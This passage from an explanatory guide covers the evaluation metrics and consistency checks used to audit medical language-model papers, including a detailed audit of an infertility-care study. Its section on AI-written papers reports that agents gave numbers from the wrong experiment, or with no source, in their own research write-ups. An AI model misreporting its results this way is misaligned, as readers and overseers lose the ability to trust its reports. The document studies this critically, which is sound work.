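Most hospitals would want the model that flags many notes, since a doctor can dismiss its 60 false alarms but may never look at the 30 patients the second model misses. Yet the model that flags many notes has the lowest accuracy of the three and the same F1 as the second. Sensitivity, the share of cases a model finds, is more useful here because it is 80% for the first model and 40% for the second. If a paper gives the sensitivity and the number of patients with the condition, readers can calculate how many patients the model missed.

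With more than two categories, researchers have to combine several F1 scores. Micro-averaging pools the counts from all $K$ categories before calculating one F1, and macro-averaging calculates an F1 for each category and then takes the mean:

$$F_1^{\text{micro}} = \frac{2\sum_k TP_k}{\sum_k (2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k)}, \qquad F_1^{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_{1,k}$$

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patient messages by urgency. It labels 10 routine messages as urgent, 20 urgent messages as routine and 18 emergencies as merely urgent:

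| Category | Messages | Correctly sorted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 890 | 0.98 |
| Urgent | 80 | 60 | 0.71 |
| Emergency | 20 | 2 | 0.18 |

The micro-averaged F1 is 0.95, which equals the accuracy because each message has exactly one label. The macro-averaged F1 is 0.63. Some researchers instead average precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and sensitivity across the categories and then combine the two averages, which gives a "macro F1" of 0.72. An unexplained "F1" could be any of these three numbers, and a hospital could not learn from any of them that the model missed 18 of 20 emergencies. Results by category would show this, and would also let readers work out which average the paper used.

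Changing the scoring formula can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench, the medical test with physician-written criteria, OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 58.4 and GPT-6 Astra 56.9. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI also reports scores that penalize answers above 2,000 characters and give shorter ones a bonus. With this adjustment, GPT-6 Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5. OpenAI labels the two versions clearly, but a paper that quotes "the HealthBench score" without specifying the version could support either ranking.

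### Correlation, ratings and reliability

Researchers sometimes report a correlation as if it were agreement. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the correct value and the model's value for case $i$, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their means. It shows how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line, even if they are far apart. Suppose three patients need 4, 6 and 10 units of insulin, and a model recommends 8, 12 and 20. The correlation is a perfect 1, and every patient gets a double dose.

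McKinney and colleagues recommend reporting correlation, agreement and error separately. The mean absolute error in the insulin example is 6.7 units, which shows the danger. If a paper reports only a correlation, readers can at least compare the two means, here 6.7 and 13.3 units, to see whether the model's values are too high or too low on average. The same caution applies to model judges, because a judge that scores every answer exactly one point higher than the experts do still correlates perfectly with them.

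A team whose expert raters give a chatbot an average of 4.2 out of five for accuracy may report that it was "84% accurate", but 84% isn't the share of correct answers. On a scale that starts at one, a chatbot with the lowest rating on every answer would be "20% accurate". An average of 4.2 across 100 replies could come from 80 fives and 20 ones, or from 20 fives and 80 fours. If a five means fully correct and a one means dangerous, the first chatbot gives 20 dangerous replies and the second gives none, so readers need the number of replies at each score. Accuracy ratings can also change when a reply's factual claims stay the same, as they did in the oral cancer study when Vollmer and colleagues removed one system's citations.

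In measurement, "reliability" means that a method gives the same result each time. Jackson and colleagues use the word for how far a model's right answers outnumber its wrong ones. This is close to the everyday meaning, but it does not show whether a model will repeat an answer. A score of zero is especially hard to interpret, because a model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores the same as one that declines every question, though only the first could harm a patient with a false answer. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in their paper.

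Accuracy and repeatability are different properties. A chatbot that always recommends the same wrong dose is perfectly repeatable, and two chatbots with the same average accuracy can differ widely in repeatability. Suppose two chatbots each get 80 of 100 questions right on average. One always answers the same 80 correctly, while the other has an 80% chance of being right on each question in each run. The first will get 80 questions right in all five of five runs, and the second only about 33.

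Jackson and colleagues checked repeatability in the usual sense by running some models ten times, and the overall scores barely changed. But a model can get different questions right in each run and still have the same overall score, so a stable score doesn't show that the model answers each question consistently.

### Win rates without ties

When raters compare two answers, papers often report a win rate. If $W$, $L$ and $T$ are the numbers of wins, losses and ties, two common formulas are

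$$\frac{W}{W + L} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{W + T/2}{W + L + T}$$

Some win rates exclude ties, while others count each tie as half a win. Suppose raters compare 100 chatbot replies with physicians' replies and record 30 wins for the chatbot, 20 losses and 50 ties. The chatbot's win rate is 60% if ties are excluded and 55% if they count as half wins, but raters preferred its reply in only 30% of comparisons. The statement "Raters preferred the chatbot 60% of the time" would therefore be false, and would leave out the most common result, a tie.

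When a win rate leaves out ties, readers can work out how often the chatbot won overall only if the paper also reports the share of ties. If half of the comparisons were ties and the chatbot won 60% of the rest, it won 30% overall. A win rate also gives every comparison the same weight. A chatbot could win 30 comparisons because of its friendlier tone, lose 20 because it missed a reason to call an ambulance, and still have a 60% win rate.

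### Word overlap as a measure of clinical quality

For summaries and other free text, software can score an answer by comparing it with a reference text that a person wrote. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has $\ell$ words, and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the common version that balances precision and recall is

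$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m + n}$$

BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, checks how many of the answer's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs also appear in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\big) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the four shares, $c$ is the length of the answer, and $r$ is the length of the reference. The first factor penalizes answers that are too short.

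Suppose the reference is "The patient has no history of penicillin allergy" and a model writes "The patient has a history of penicillin allergy". Seven of the eight words match, so the sentence scores 0.88 on ROUGE-L and 0.50 on BLEU. Another model writes "She isn't allergic to penicillin", which is correct but shares only one word with the reference, so it scores 0.15 on ROUGE-L and 0 on BLEU. Both metrics measure shared wording, so here they give the false sentence a higher score than the correct one.

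Croxford and colleagues call ROUGE-L the standard automated score for summaries, but judge word-overlap scores inadequate for medicine. Later metrics such as BERTScore compare representations of words in context, so they handle paraphrases better. Others match medical concepts from a standard vocabulary. But both the reference and the false sentence mention a penicillin allergy, so matching concepts would not reveal the error unless the software also detected the "no". Readers can't work out the number of clinical errors from any of these scores, so they need experts' checks of the facts or the summaries themselves.

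ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap, may not be comparable between papers. *CiteBench* (2022) found that switching ROUGE packages raised scores by about three points, largely because one package reduced words to their stems before comparing them. A paper that compares its ROUGE score with an earlier paper's could therefore report an improvement that comes entirely from the difference in software.

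### How common are these errors?

No audit appears to have counted how many applied papers misname a metric or use one as evidence for something it doesn't measure. The closest evidence comes from computer science. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023), a review of more than 2,000 publications that used ROUGE, found that authors routinely left out important settings, so most of the reported scores can't be reproduced. It also found that thousands of papers used defective software that produced wrong scores. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that every paper that introduced a summarization model at the main language-processing conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and that 69% used no other automated metric. Applied researchers have since moved towards expert ratings and model judges, so these figures are a poor guide to current medical papers.

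In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks to check whether they measure what they are meant to measure. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability they wanted to test, chose the tasks and scored the answers. These weaknesses are good reason to doubt that a score for "reasoning" or "safety" measures those things, but the review doesn't show how often researchers mislabel results in hospital studies.

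Even when a paper gives a metric's name and formula correctly, its results can contain errors that readers can't see. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, tried to reproduce the results for four text metrics and ran into problems with three. For one metric, the developers' code read the wrong column of a data file when calculating how well the metric's scores correlated with human ratings. The mistake raised the reported correlation by five points and was found only because another team reran the analysis.

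## Means, variances and scores that cannot be right

Nobody could have found that wrong column by reading the paper. Other errors are easier to catch because they produce numbers that are impossible if the study was done as described. A consistency check is a calculation that can detect such numbers, often with only the paper and a calculator. If a number fails the check, either the number or the description of the study is wrong, though a number that passes may still be wrong.

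### Impossible means

The simplest check is GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised for research in psychology. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 174 gives a mean of 6.96 and 175 gives 7.00, so no set of 25 ratings can have a mean of 6.98.

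In general, if $n$ whole-number ratings have a mean of $M$ to two decimal places, there must be a whole number $S$ (the sum of the ratings) for which

$$\left|\frac{S}{n} - M\right| \le 0.005$$

Possible means of $n$ whole-number ratings are $1/n$ apart. With 25 ratings, only one in four two-decimal values is possible, so a mean with random final digits has a 75% chance of failing the GRIM test. With 100 ratings or more, every two-decimal value is possible and the test is useless. GRIM therefore suits the small samples that are common in medical papers. It can't test the invented hospital study's mean of 4.2, which comes from 300 ratings and has only one decimal place.

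Percentages are easier to test because a figure such as 76.49% is a proportion to four decimal places. GRIM can therefore find errors even when a model has answered several thousand questions.

### The smallest and largest possible standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely ratings spread around their mean. Suppose a paper reports 20 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with a mean of 4.35 and an SD of 0.21. The mean is possible, since 87/20 is 4.35. The SD is too small, even if all the ratings are fours and fives, which is as close together as they can be with that mean. The SD would be largest if nearly all the ratings were ones and fives.

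Two simple facts give the exact limits. No whole number lies between 4 and 5, so $(x-4)(x-5)$ is never negative for a whole-number rating $x$. No rating lies outside the scale, so $(x-1)(5-x)$ is never negative either. Expanding these products and adding them up over all $n$ ratings gives two expressions for the sum of squared deviations from the mean:

$$\sum_i (x_i - M)^2 = n(M-4)(5-M) + \sum_i (x_i-4)(x_i-5)$$

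$$\sum_i (x_i - M)^2 = n(M-1)(5-M) - \sum_i (x_i-1)(5-x_i)$$

The sum at the end of each line is zero or more, so the total must lie between $n(M-4)(5-M)$ and $n(M-1)(5-M)$. Dividing by $n-1$ and taking the square root gives the limits for the sample SD, $s$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{20 \times 0.35 \times 0.65}{19}} \le s \le \sqrt{\frac{20 \times 3.35 \times 0.65}{19}}, \qquad 0.49 \le s \le 1.51$$

For other data, the lower limit on the SD uses the whole numbers on either side of the mean, and the upper limit uses the ends of the scale. The upper limit is slightly too high here, because 20 ratings of only one and five can't average exactly 4.35. The largest SD that real ratings can have is 1.46, from 16 fives, one four and three ones.

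Unlike GRIM, these limits work in samples of any size. The hospital study's 300 ratings have a mean of 4.2, so their SD must be at least 0.36, even allowing for rounding of the mean.

### GRIMMER and SPRITE

Many SDs within the limits are also impossible. GRIMMER, which Jordan Anaya developed from GRIM, finds them by using the sum of the squared ratings:

$$\sum_i x_i^2 = (n-1)s^2 + nM^2$$

This sum must be a whole number, and it must be odd exactly when the sum of the ratings is odd, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even. The 20 ratings above add up to 87, so the sum of their squares must be odd. An SD of 0.54 is impossible because it would require a sum of 384, which is even. The nearest possible values are 0.49 and 0.59, from sums of 383 and 385. GRIMMER also loses its power in large samples.

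SPRITE reconstructs data sets that could have produced a reported mean and SD. The software starts with a set of values that has the reported mean and changes them until the SD matches too. The reader then judges whether the result is believable, which takes care because many different data sets can share a mean and an SD. Crone and Green describe a Cornell Food and Brand Lab study of young children in which the reported mean and SD implied that some of the children had eaten at least 46 carrots. Other investigators used GRIM, GRIMMER and other checks to find at least 150 inconsistencies and impossibilities in four of the lab's papers. Journals eventually retracted 15 of the lab's studies.

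The same method can reveal harm when the reported numbers are correct. Suppose 20 chatbot replies have an average safety score of 4.35 with an SD of 1.46, where a score of one means dangerous. The only ratings that fit are 16 fives, one four and three ones, so three of the 20 replies were dangerous.

### Innocent explanations

Crone and Green stress that an anomaly alone is not enough to conclude that anyone committed misconduct. Most failures have duller explanations, and readers should consider those first:

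| Possible cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The paper prints a standard error as an SD | An SD of 0.94 across 20 ratings gives a standard error of 0.94/√20, or 0.21 |
| Each score is an average over raters | If three raters score each of 20 answers, the 20 averages can have an SD as low as 0.07 |
| Each score is an average over items | If 25 people each answer two mood questions, a mean of 6.98 is possible, because 349/50 = 6.98 |
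| The SD describes reruns, not questions | Five runs of a model can have nearly identical overall averages, however much the scores for individual questions vary |
| The team dropped a case | A mean of 4.29 is impossible for 25 ratings but possible for 24, because 103/24 = 4.29 |
| Software rounds differently | 33/8 is 4.125, which may appear as 4.12 or 4.13 |

Reporting a standard error as an SD can mislead readers even when it is an honest mistake. If the 0.21 in the earlier example is a standard error, the SD is about 0.94, and at least one of the 20 ratings must be three or lower. A reader who took 0.21 for the SD would think the answers were all about equally good. Readers should therefore check the methods section for the number of raters, items and excluded cases, and ask the authors if the paper doesn't give them.

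### Checking p-values with statcheck

A test statistic and its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) determine the p-value, so readers can check the three against each other when a paper reports them all. The program statcheck automates this by extracting the statistics from an article's text, recalculating each p-value and marking any mismatch as an inconsistency. If the mismatch moves a result across the usual 0.05 threshold, statcheck calls it a gross inconsistency. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used the program on more than 250,000 results.

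Statcheck allows for rounding. If a paper reports a $t$ statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05, the recalculated p-value is 0.055. But the unrounded statistic could be as high as 2.05, which gives 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Statcheck reads only results written exactly in American Psychological Association format, so it misses most results in tables. In one comparison, it found 67.5% of the results that a manual check did. It also ignores corrections for multiple tests, so it can flag a correct p-value. Even a real mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong. If an author types 1.203 instead of 12.03 for the test statistic, the p-value next to it may be right.

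### Checking accuracy and F1 with mlscorecheck

Studies of yes-or-no tasks often report accuracy, sensitivity and F1, which all come from the same four counts and so can't vary independently. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) presents software that searches for a set of counts that fits all the reported scores.

Their example has 100 positive cases and 1,000 negative ones, with a sensitivity of 0.81, an accuracy of 0.8464 and an F1 of 0.4894. The sensitivity means the model found 81 of the positives. The accuracy means it got 931 of the 1,100 cases right, so it was right on 850 negatives. That leaves 19 missed positives and 150 false alarms, which give an F1 of 162/331, or 0.4894, matching the stated score.

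If the paper had reported an accuracy of 0.8474, the check would fail, because 932 correct cases give 0.8473 and 933 give 0.8482. The check would also fail if a reader wrongly assumed 110 positives, so its result is reliable only if the reader has understood the study.

An earlier version of the method revealed a flaw in research on finding blood vessels in retinal images. Kovács and Fazekas report that the flaw, which relates to the images' circular field of view, distorted the ranking of algorithms in almost all of more than 100 papers. Those papers cover medical machine learning, not language models, but they report many of the same kinds of scores.

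### The infertility study

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually good test case because it compares SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same task and reports detailed results. It uses 8,201 treatment records from one Chinese university hospital. The model had to use details such as a patient's age, hormone levels and ultrasound findings to identify the type of infertility and give an initial diagnosis. It also had to choose one of 11 treatments, a regimen for stimulating the ovaries and a starting dose of hormones.

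The team started with OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Meta's Llama 3, and fine-tuned it on 80% of the records to produce the SFT model. The training answers combined the doctors' recorded decisions with reasoning generated by a language model. The team then assembled 1,678 cases, many of them rare or easily confused, and trained the SFT model further on 80% of them. For DPO, the preferred answer was based on the hospital's record and the rejected answer came from the SFT model. For GRPO, the reward depended on how well the type of infertility, treatment, regimen and dose matched the record. A fourth version was the SFT model with clinical guidance in its prompt.

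For each of 100 cases, reproductive medicine specialists then compared the answers from the SFT model, the GRPO model and the hospital's record without knowing which was which.

| Result | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (infertility type, treatment, regimen) | 76.69% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| Treatment, accuracy | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Treatment, macro-averaged F1 | 49.18% | 46.62% | 52.99% |
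| Stimulation regimen, accuracy | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Diagnosis at least partly correct | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Doctors' choice of best answer | 51.2% | not tested | 26.2% |

The doctors chose the recorded treatment in the remaining 22.7% of comparisons. GRPO had the best average accuracy, but doctors preferred the SFT model's answers about twice as often as GRPO's. Liu and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox" and suggest that GRPO made the reasoning worse because it rewarded only the final decisions.

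### Checking the infertility study's numbers

Much of the arithmetic is sound. The numbers of records for the 11 treatments add up to 8,201, and the averages in the results table are correct. The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but every accuracy figure for SFT, DPO and GRPO fits 821 cases, about a tenth of the records. For example, 628/821 is 76.49%.

Two accuracy figures for the version with guidance in its prompt don't match the sample size. One is its treatment accuracy of 74.76%, since 613 correct answers out of 821 would give 74.67% and 614 would give 74.79%. The team may have dropped an answer without a readable treatment, as 613/820 is 74.76%.

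The text and table in Liu and colleagues' paper sometimes do not match. The text says that DPO raised the F1 for treatment by 2.44 points compared with SFT, but the table shows a fall of 2.56. A rise of 2.44 would require an F1 of 51.62%, exactly five points above the 46.62% in the table. The table's average F1 for DPO uses 46.62%, so the mistake is more likely to be in the text. The text also gives GRPO's fall in F1 for the regimen as 0.98 points, while the table gives 0.88.

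The discrepancy in the p-values matters more because it changes whether the SFT model's advantages are statistically significant. The abstract gives p-values of 0.035 for reasoning and 0.019 for the feasibility of the treatment plan, while the results section gives 0.033 and 0.015. The paper corrects for its three comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next by 3/2, then lowers any adjusted value that exceeds the one after it. The abstract's p-values both adjust to 0.0525, just above the 0.05 threshold. Those in the results section adjust to about 0.0495 for reasoning and 0.045 for feasibility, just below it.

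The reported effect sizes help to decide between the two. In a paired comparison of $n$ cases, an effect size $d$ based on the differences between pairs gives

$$t = d\sqrt{n}$$

For reasoning, $d$ is 0.22 and $n$ is 100, so $t$ is 2.2 and the p-value is about 0.030. For feasibility, $d$ is 0.25, so $t$ is 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.014. Allowing for rounding, these p-values fit those in the results but not those in the abstract. These calculations assume that the team calculated $d$ from paired differences, which the paper doesn't specify.

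### Rebuilding the treatment results

For each treatment, the paper prints the precision, sensitivity (which it calls recall) and F1 of both models. These percentages allow a reader to recover the number of patients:

| Recorded treatment | Cases | SFT correct | GRPO correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in vitro fertilization (IVF) | 483 | 418 | 443 |
| Standard sperm injection (ICSI) | 96 | 61 | 52 |
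| Short-protocol IVF | 76 | 9 | 12 |
| Genetic testing, chromosome rearrangements (PGT-SR) | 49 or 48 | 46 | 46 |
| ICSI with surgically retrieved sperm | 33 | 25 | 24 |
| Genetic testing, chromosome number (PGT-A) | 27 or 28 | 21 | 23 |
| IVF with donor sperm | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| IVF combined with ICSI | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Genetic testing, single-gene disease (PGT-M) | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| ICSI with frozen or donor sperm | 4 | 2 | 2 |
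| Total | 821 | 606 | 628 |

The totals match the accuracy figures in the main results, which is strong evidence that the reconstruction is right. The SFT model's sensitivities of 77.78% for PGT-A and 93.88% for PGT-SR fit 21/27 and 46/49, while GRPO's 82.14% and 95.83% fit 23/28 and 46/48. Both models should have had the same cases, so one patient seems to have moved from PGT-SR to PGT-A between the two evaluations, perhaps because someone corrected a label. One case hardly affects the results, but the change suggests that the team didn't score both models against the same answer key.

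The precision of GRPO for PGT-M appears as 1.00 in a column of percentages. It should be 100, since only that value fits the F1 next to it.

A larger problem affects macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the separate treatments. The SFT model's 11 scores add up to 639.30, and GRPO's add up to 635.90. The reported averages are what a reader gets by dividing the SFT total by 13 and the GRPO total by 12:

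$$\frac{639.30}{13} = 49.18, \qquad \frac{635.90}{12} = 52.99$$

Dividing both totals by 11 gives SFT 58.1% and GRPO 57.8%, which eliminates GRPO's reported lead of 3.81 points. The lead probably arose innocently, from widely used software that counts any label in a model's answers as a category, even if it never appears in the records, and gives it an F1 of zero. The SFT model probably produced two such labels and GRPO one. Penalizing invalid labels is reasonable, but the resulting lead isn't evidence that GRPO was better at choosing among the 11 real treatments.

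### Which of the study's conclusions survive

The doctors' preference for SFT over GRPO still holds. Liu and colleagues report no significance test, but even if we count only one choice per case, with 51 of the 100 for SFT and 26 for GRPO, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The finding applies to one panel, one small model and one hospital's cases.

The paper doesn't state how many doctors were on the panel. The percentages fit six doctors who each judged all 100 cases, which would give 307, 157 and 136 choices for the three sources. However, the reported hallucination rate of 18.61% for SFT doesn't fit 600 ratings, since 111 of 600 is 18.50% and 112 is 18.67%. That figure may come from an incomplete set of ratings.

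The study's evidence that doctors preferred SFT's answers is stronger than its evidence for why they did. On separate five-point scales, SFT scored only 0.09 points higher for reasoning and 0.12 higher for feasibility, and whether these differences are significant after correction depends on which p-values are right.

GRPO was only slightly more accurate than SFT. It got 22 more treatments right, 11 fewer regimens and the same number of infertility types, for a net gain of 11 correct decisions out of 2,463. Its largest gain was 25 more correct cases in standard IVF, the most common treatment, but it got nine fewer standard ICSI cases right. The 20.9-point rise in F1 for PGT-M comes from only three more correct cases and two fewer false alarms, although Liu and colleagues emphasize GRPO's improvement on rare treatments.

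Even this lead may be too large, because the DPO and GRPO models may have been trained on some of the cases later used to test them. Liu and colleagues write that they drew the material for further training from the SFT model's answers on "both training and test sets", though the wording may be careless. Such leakage would tend to favor GRPO, so it wouldn't explain why doctors preferred SFT.

The study can't show that models outperform doctors, because the human answers came from brief treatment records and nobody compared patients' outcomes. It also can't show what happens when a model learns from doctors' preferences, because GRPO rewarded the model for matching the records and no doctor compared the pairs of answers used for DPO. The doctors also never rated the DPO model. Its partial match rate for diagnoses fell from 87.45% to 41.29%, far too much for a small arithmetic error to explain,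 but this result comes from one training run with one way of making pairs.

In February 2026, the preprint record for Liu and colleagues still listed only the original version of November 22, 2025, and a title search found no journal version. Liu, Long and colleagues' *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2026) is a separate study by the same group. The errors in the infertility paper could be found because it reports so much detail. A paper that reported only average accuracy and the doctors' choices would have passed almost all of these checks.

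### How common are impossible numbers?

The best-known error rates come from psychology. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible mean in 36 of the 71 papers they could test with GRIM. Using statcheck, Nuijten and colleagues found at least one inconsistent p-value in 49.6% of 16,695 articles from 1985 to 2013, and a gross inconsistency in 12.9%. The rates for individual p-values were lower, with 9.7% inconsistent and 1.4% grossly so. Gross errors were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). This may be because authors are less likely to double-check results they hoped for, or because journals are more likely to publish them.

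Nuijten and colleagues also list two smaller audits, in which 31.5% of 44 medical articles and 10.1% of 345 psychiatric articles had at least one inconsistent p-value. The audits counted different kinds of results, so these rates aren't directly comparable.

These rates can't be applied to language-model studies, which report different statistics in different formats. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on checking reported numbers and mentions no audit of applied language-model papers. The infertility study is a single paper, so it can't be used to estimate how often others contain similar errors.

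### Wrong numbers in papers written by AI

AI agents can now run experiments and write complete papers, which creates new ways for errors to enter the reported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open problems in the computational and physical sciences. A model judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

To find out what had gone wrong, the team traced individual numbers back to the agents' files. Of 211 reported results, 158 had the right source and 53 did not. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number existed in the files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or the baseline model. One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported the result of a single run as an average over three. The other six numbers had no source in the files, though some may have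 come from calculations that the agent didn't save.

GRIM and statcheck would miss many of these errors, because a real number from the wrong experiment is usually a possible one. A simple search for the number in the result files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results. A stricter program also checked whether the words around the number matched the source. Of the 85 results it accepted, 78 were correct, but it failed to confirm about half of the correctly sourced results in the sample, so its failure to confirm a number is poor evidence that the number is wrong. The method also requires the original result files, which readers of applied papers rarely have.

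Wholly invented tables are a different problem. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had language models write papers on language processing with made-up results. Three doctoral students in computer science tried to tell 25 of the invented tables from 25 real ones. Their area under the curve (AUC), the chance of rating a random invented table as more suspicious than a random real one, was 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

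Software did much better. Its AUC was 0.987 for whole papers by the model whose output it was trained on and 0.883 for papers by a newer model. Its most useful clue was a mismatch between conventional headings and unusual digits. Real tables also tended to have more consistent differences between neighboring values. These results come from one field and from papers the researchers generated themselves, so they don't show how well the software would detect a few invented numbers in a medical paper.

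Readers might ask a chat model to do the checking, but the way they ask matters. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a claim that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed with a company, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A quick calculation shows that this interval is far too narrow:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} = 0.017$$

The interval should extend about 1.7 percentage points on either side of 75%, not 0.03. When asked to review the claim alone, the models identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. They were much worse at spotting some other impossible statistics, and they criticized every valid claim they were given.

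When the models had to combine four conflicting sources into one estimate, they largely ignored such flaws. Adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of methods increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Even when a prompt named the exact checks to perform, the models didn't reliably distinguish the two. Where the prompt led them to give less weight to impossible statistics, they gave less weight to valid ones too. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and newer ones may do better. But a short program can check GRIM, the SD limits and p-values with the same result every time, however credible the rest of the paper sounds.

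## Missing and weak baselines

Even an accuracy figure that passes every consistency check is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the infertility study, the GRPO model chose the recorded treatment in 76.5% of 821 cases. A rule that ignored the patient and always chose standard IVF, the most common treatment, would have matched the records in 483 cases, or 58.8%, which is 17.7 percentage points lower.

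That rule is a baseline, and different claims need different ones. A paper on a preference-tuned model may need all five of these:

| Baseline | Claim that fails without it |
|---|---|
| A trivial rule, such as always giving the most common answer | The model has learned something about the task |
| The same model before tuning | Tuning improved the model |
| The same model after SFT on the same data | Preference tuning added something that imitation did not |
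| A current general model with an equally good prompt | The tuned model is worth building or using |
| The professional, or usual practice | The model does the job as well as people do it now |

A paper that tests a ready-made chat model can omit the second and third rows if it makes no claims about what tuning contributed, but it still needs the others.

A baseline can also be present but weak. The comparison model may be two years old, nobody may have tried to improve its prompt, or the doctors in the human group may have had four minutes and no reference books. Weak baselines are harder to notice than missing ones because the results table looks complete.

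### Medical models and the general models behind them

The most careful work on this problem concerns continued pretraining, in which developers further train a general model to predict the next token in medical text. This differs from preference tuning, but the effect of either can be measured by comparing the resulting model with the one it started from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models, and two that also read images, with their original general models. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, extended the work to ten language models and added questions about clinical notes.

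The medical models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were mostly based on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, so their scores are out of date, but the method still applies. Of the nine earlier publications that introduced these models, six compared the medical model with the general model it came from. Two of the nine partly accounted for the effect of prompts, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

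Jeong and colleagues used 13 sets of questions on medical knowledge, eight based on clinical notes and eight about images, all with a fixed list of possible answers. They chose a prompt separately for each model and each set. To do this they drew ten random layouts, added a standard one, and combined each with ten different sets of three worked examples, which gave 110 prompts. They tried these on up to 500 validation questions, kept the most accurate prompt and used it for the final test. In the "zero-shot" version, without worked examples, they varied only the layout. (Where a medical model's developers had recommended a layout, they kept it.)

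The group then calculated the difference in accuracy on the $n$ test questions:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - g_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the medical model answered question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $g_i$ is the same for the general model. To estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, they drew $n$ questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculated the difference, and did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval. The medical model won if the whole interval was above zero, lost if it was all below zero, and tied otherwise.

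Suppose a medical model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the general model gets 66, with 12 questions that only the medical model got right and 8 that only the general model did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +13 points, so the result is a tie, though many papers would have reported it as a four-point improvement.

These are the results for all the pairs, as percentages of the comparisons:

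| Test | Medical model wins | Ties | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, zero-shot | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Images, zero-shot | 6.3 | 75.0 | 18.8 |
| Images, three examples | 6.3 | 81.3 | 12.5 |
| Medical knowledge, after SFT | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
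| Clinical notes, after SFT | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |
| Images, after SFT | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

Without further fine-tuning, the medical models as a group lost more often than they won in each of the six tests, though a few language models won more than they lost on medical knowledge or clinical notes. Only BioMistral-7B did so on medical knowledge both with and without examples. OpenBioLLM-8B, which the infertility team later used as its starting point, lost seven of its 13 zero-shot comparisons and won none.

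The losses were less serious than they look, because many came from answers in a format the scoring software couldn't accept. When the group forced every model to pick one of the answer letters, losses on medical knowledge fell to 14.6%, with or without examples, while wins stayed at 16.9% or below. Failing to follow a format is a practical problem in a hospital, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost medical knowledge. The extra pretraining probably made no detectable difference in most cases.

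Medical training did help as preparation for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the questions' training sets, the medical models won more than half of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, which are closer to a doctor's work, nine in ten comparisons were ties.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data explains this. Most of the medical models had trained on articles from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and general models' training data often includes the same articles. The group tested only questions with fixed answers, so medical training could still improve open-ended advice.

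### When only one side gets a good prompt

The group then repeated the comparisons with a deliberately less careful method. They chose the prompt that suited the medical model, used it for both models, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. The medical models' share of zero-shot wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on medical knowledge, from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes and from 6.3% to 62.5% on images.

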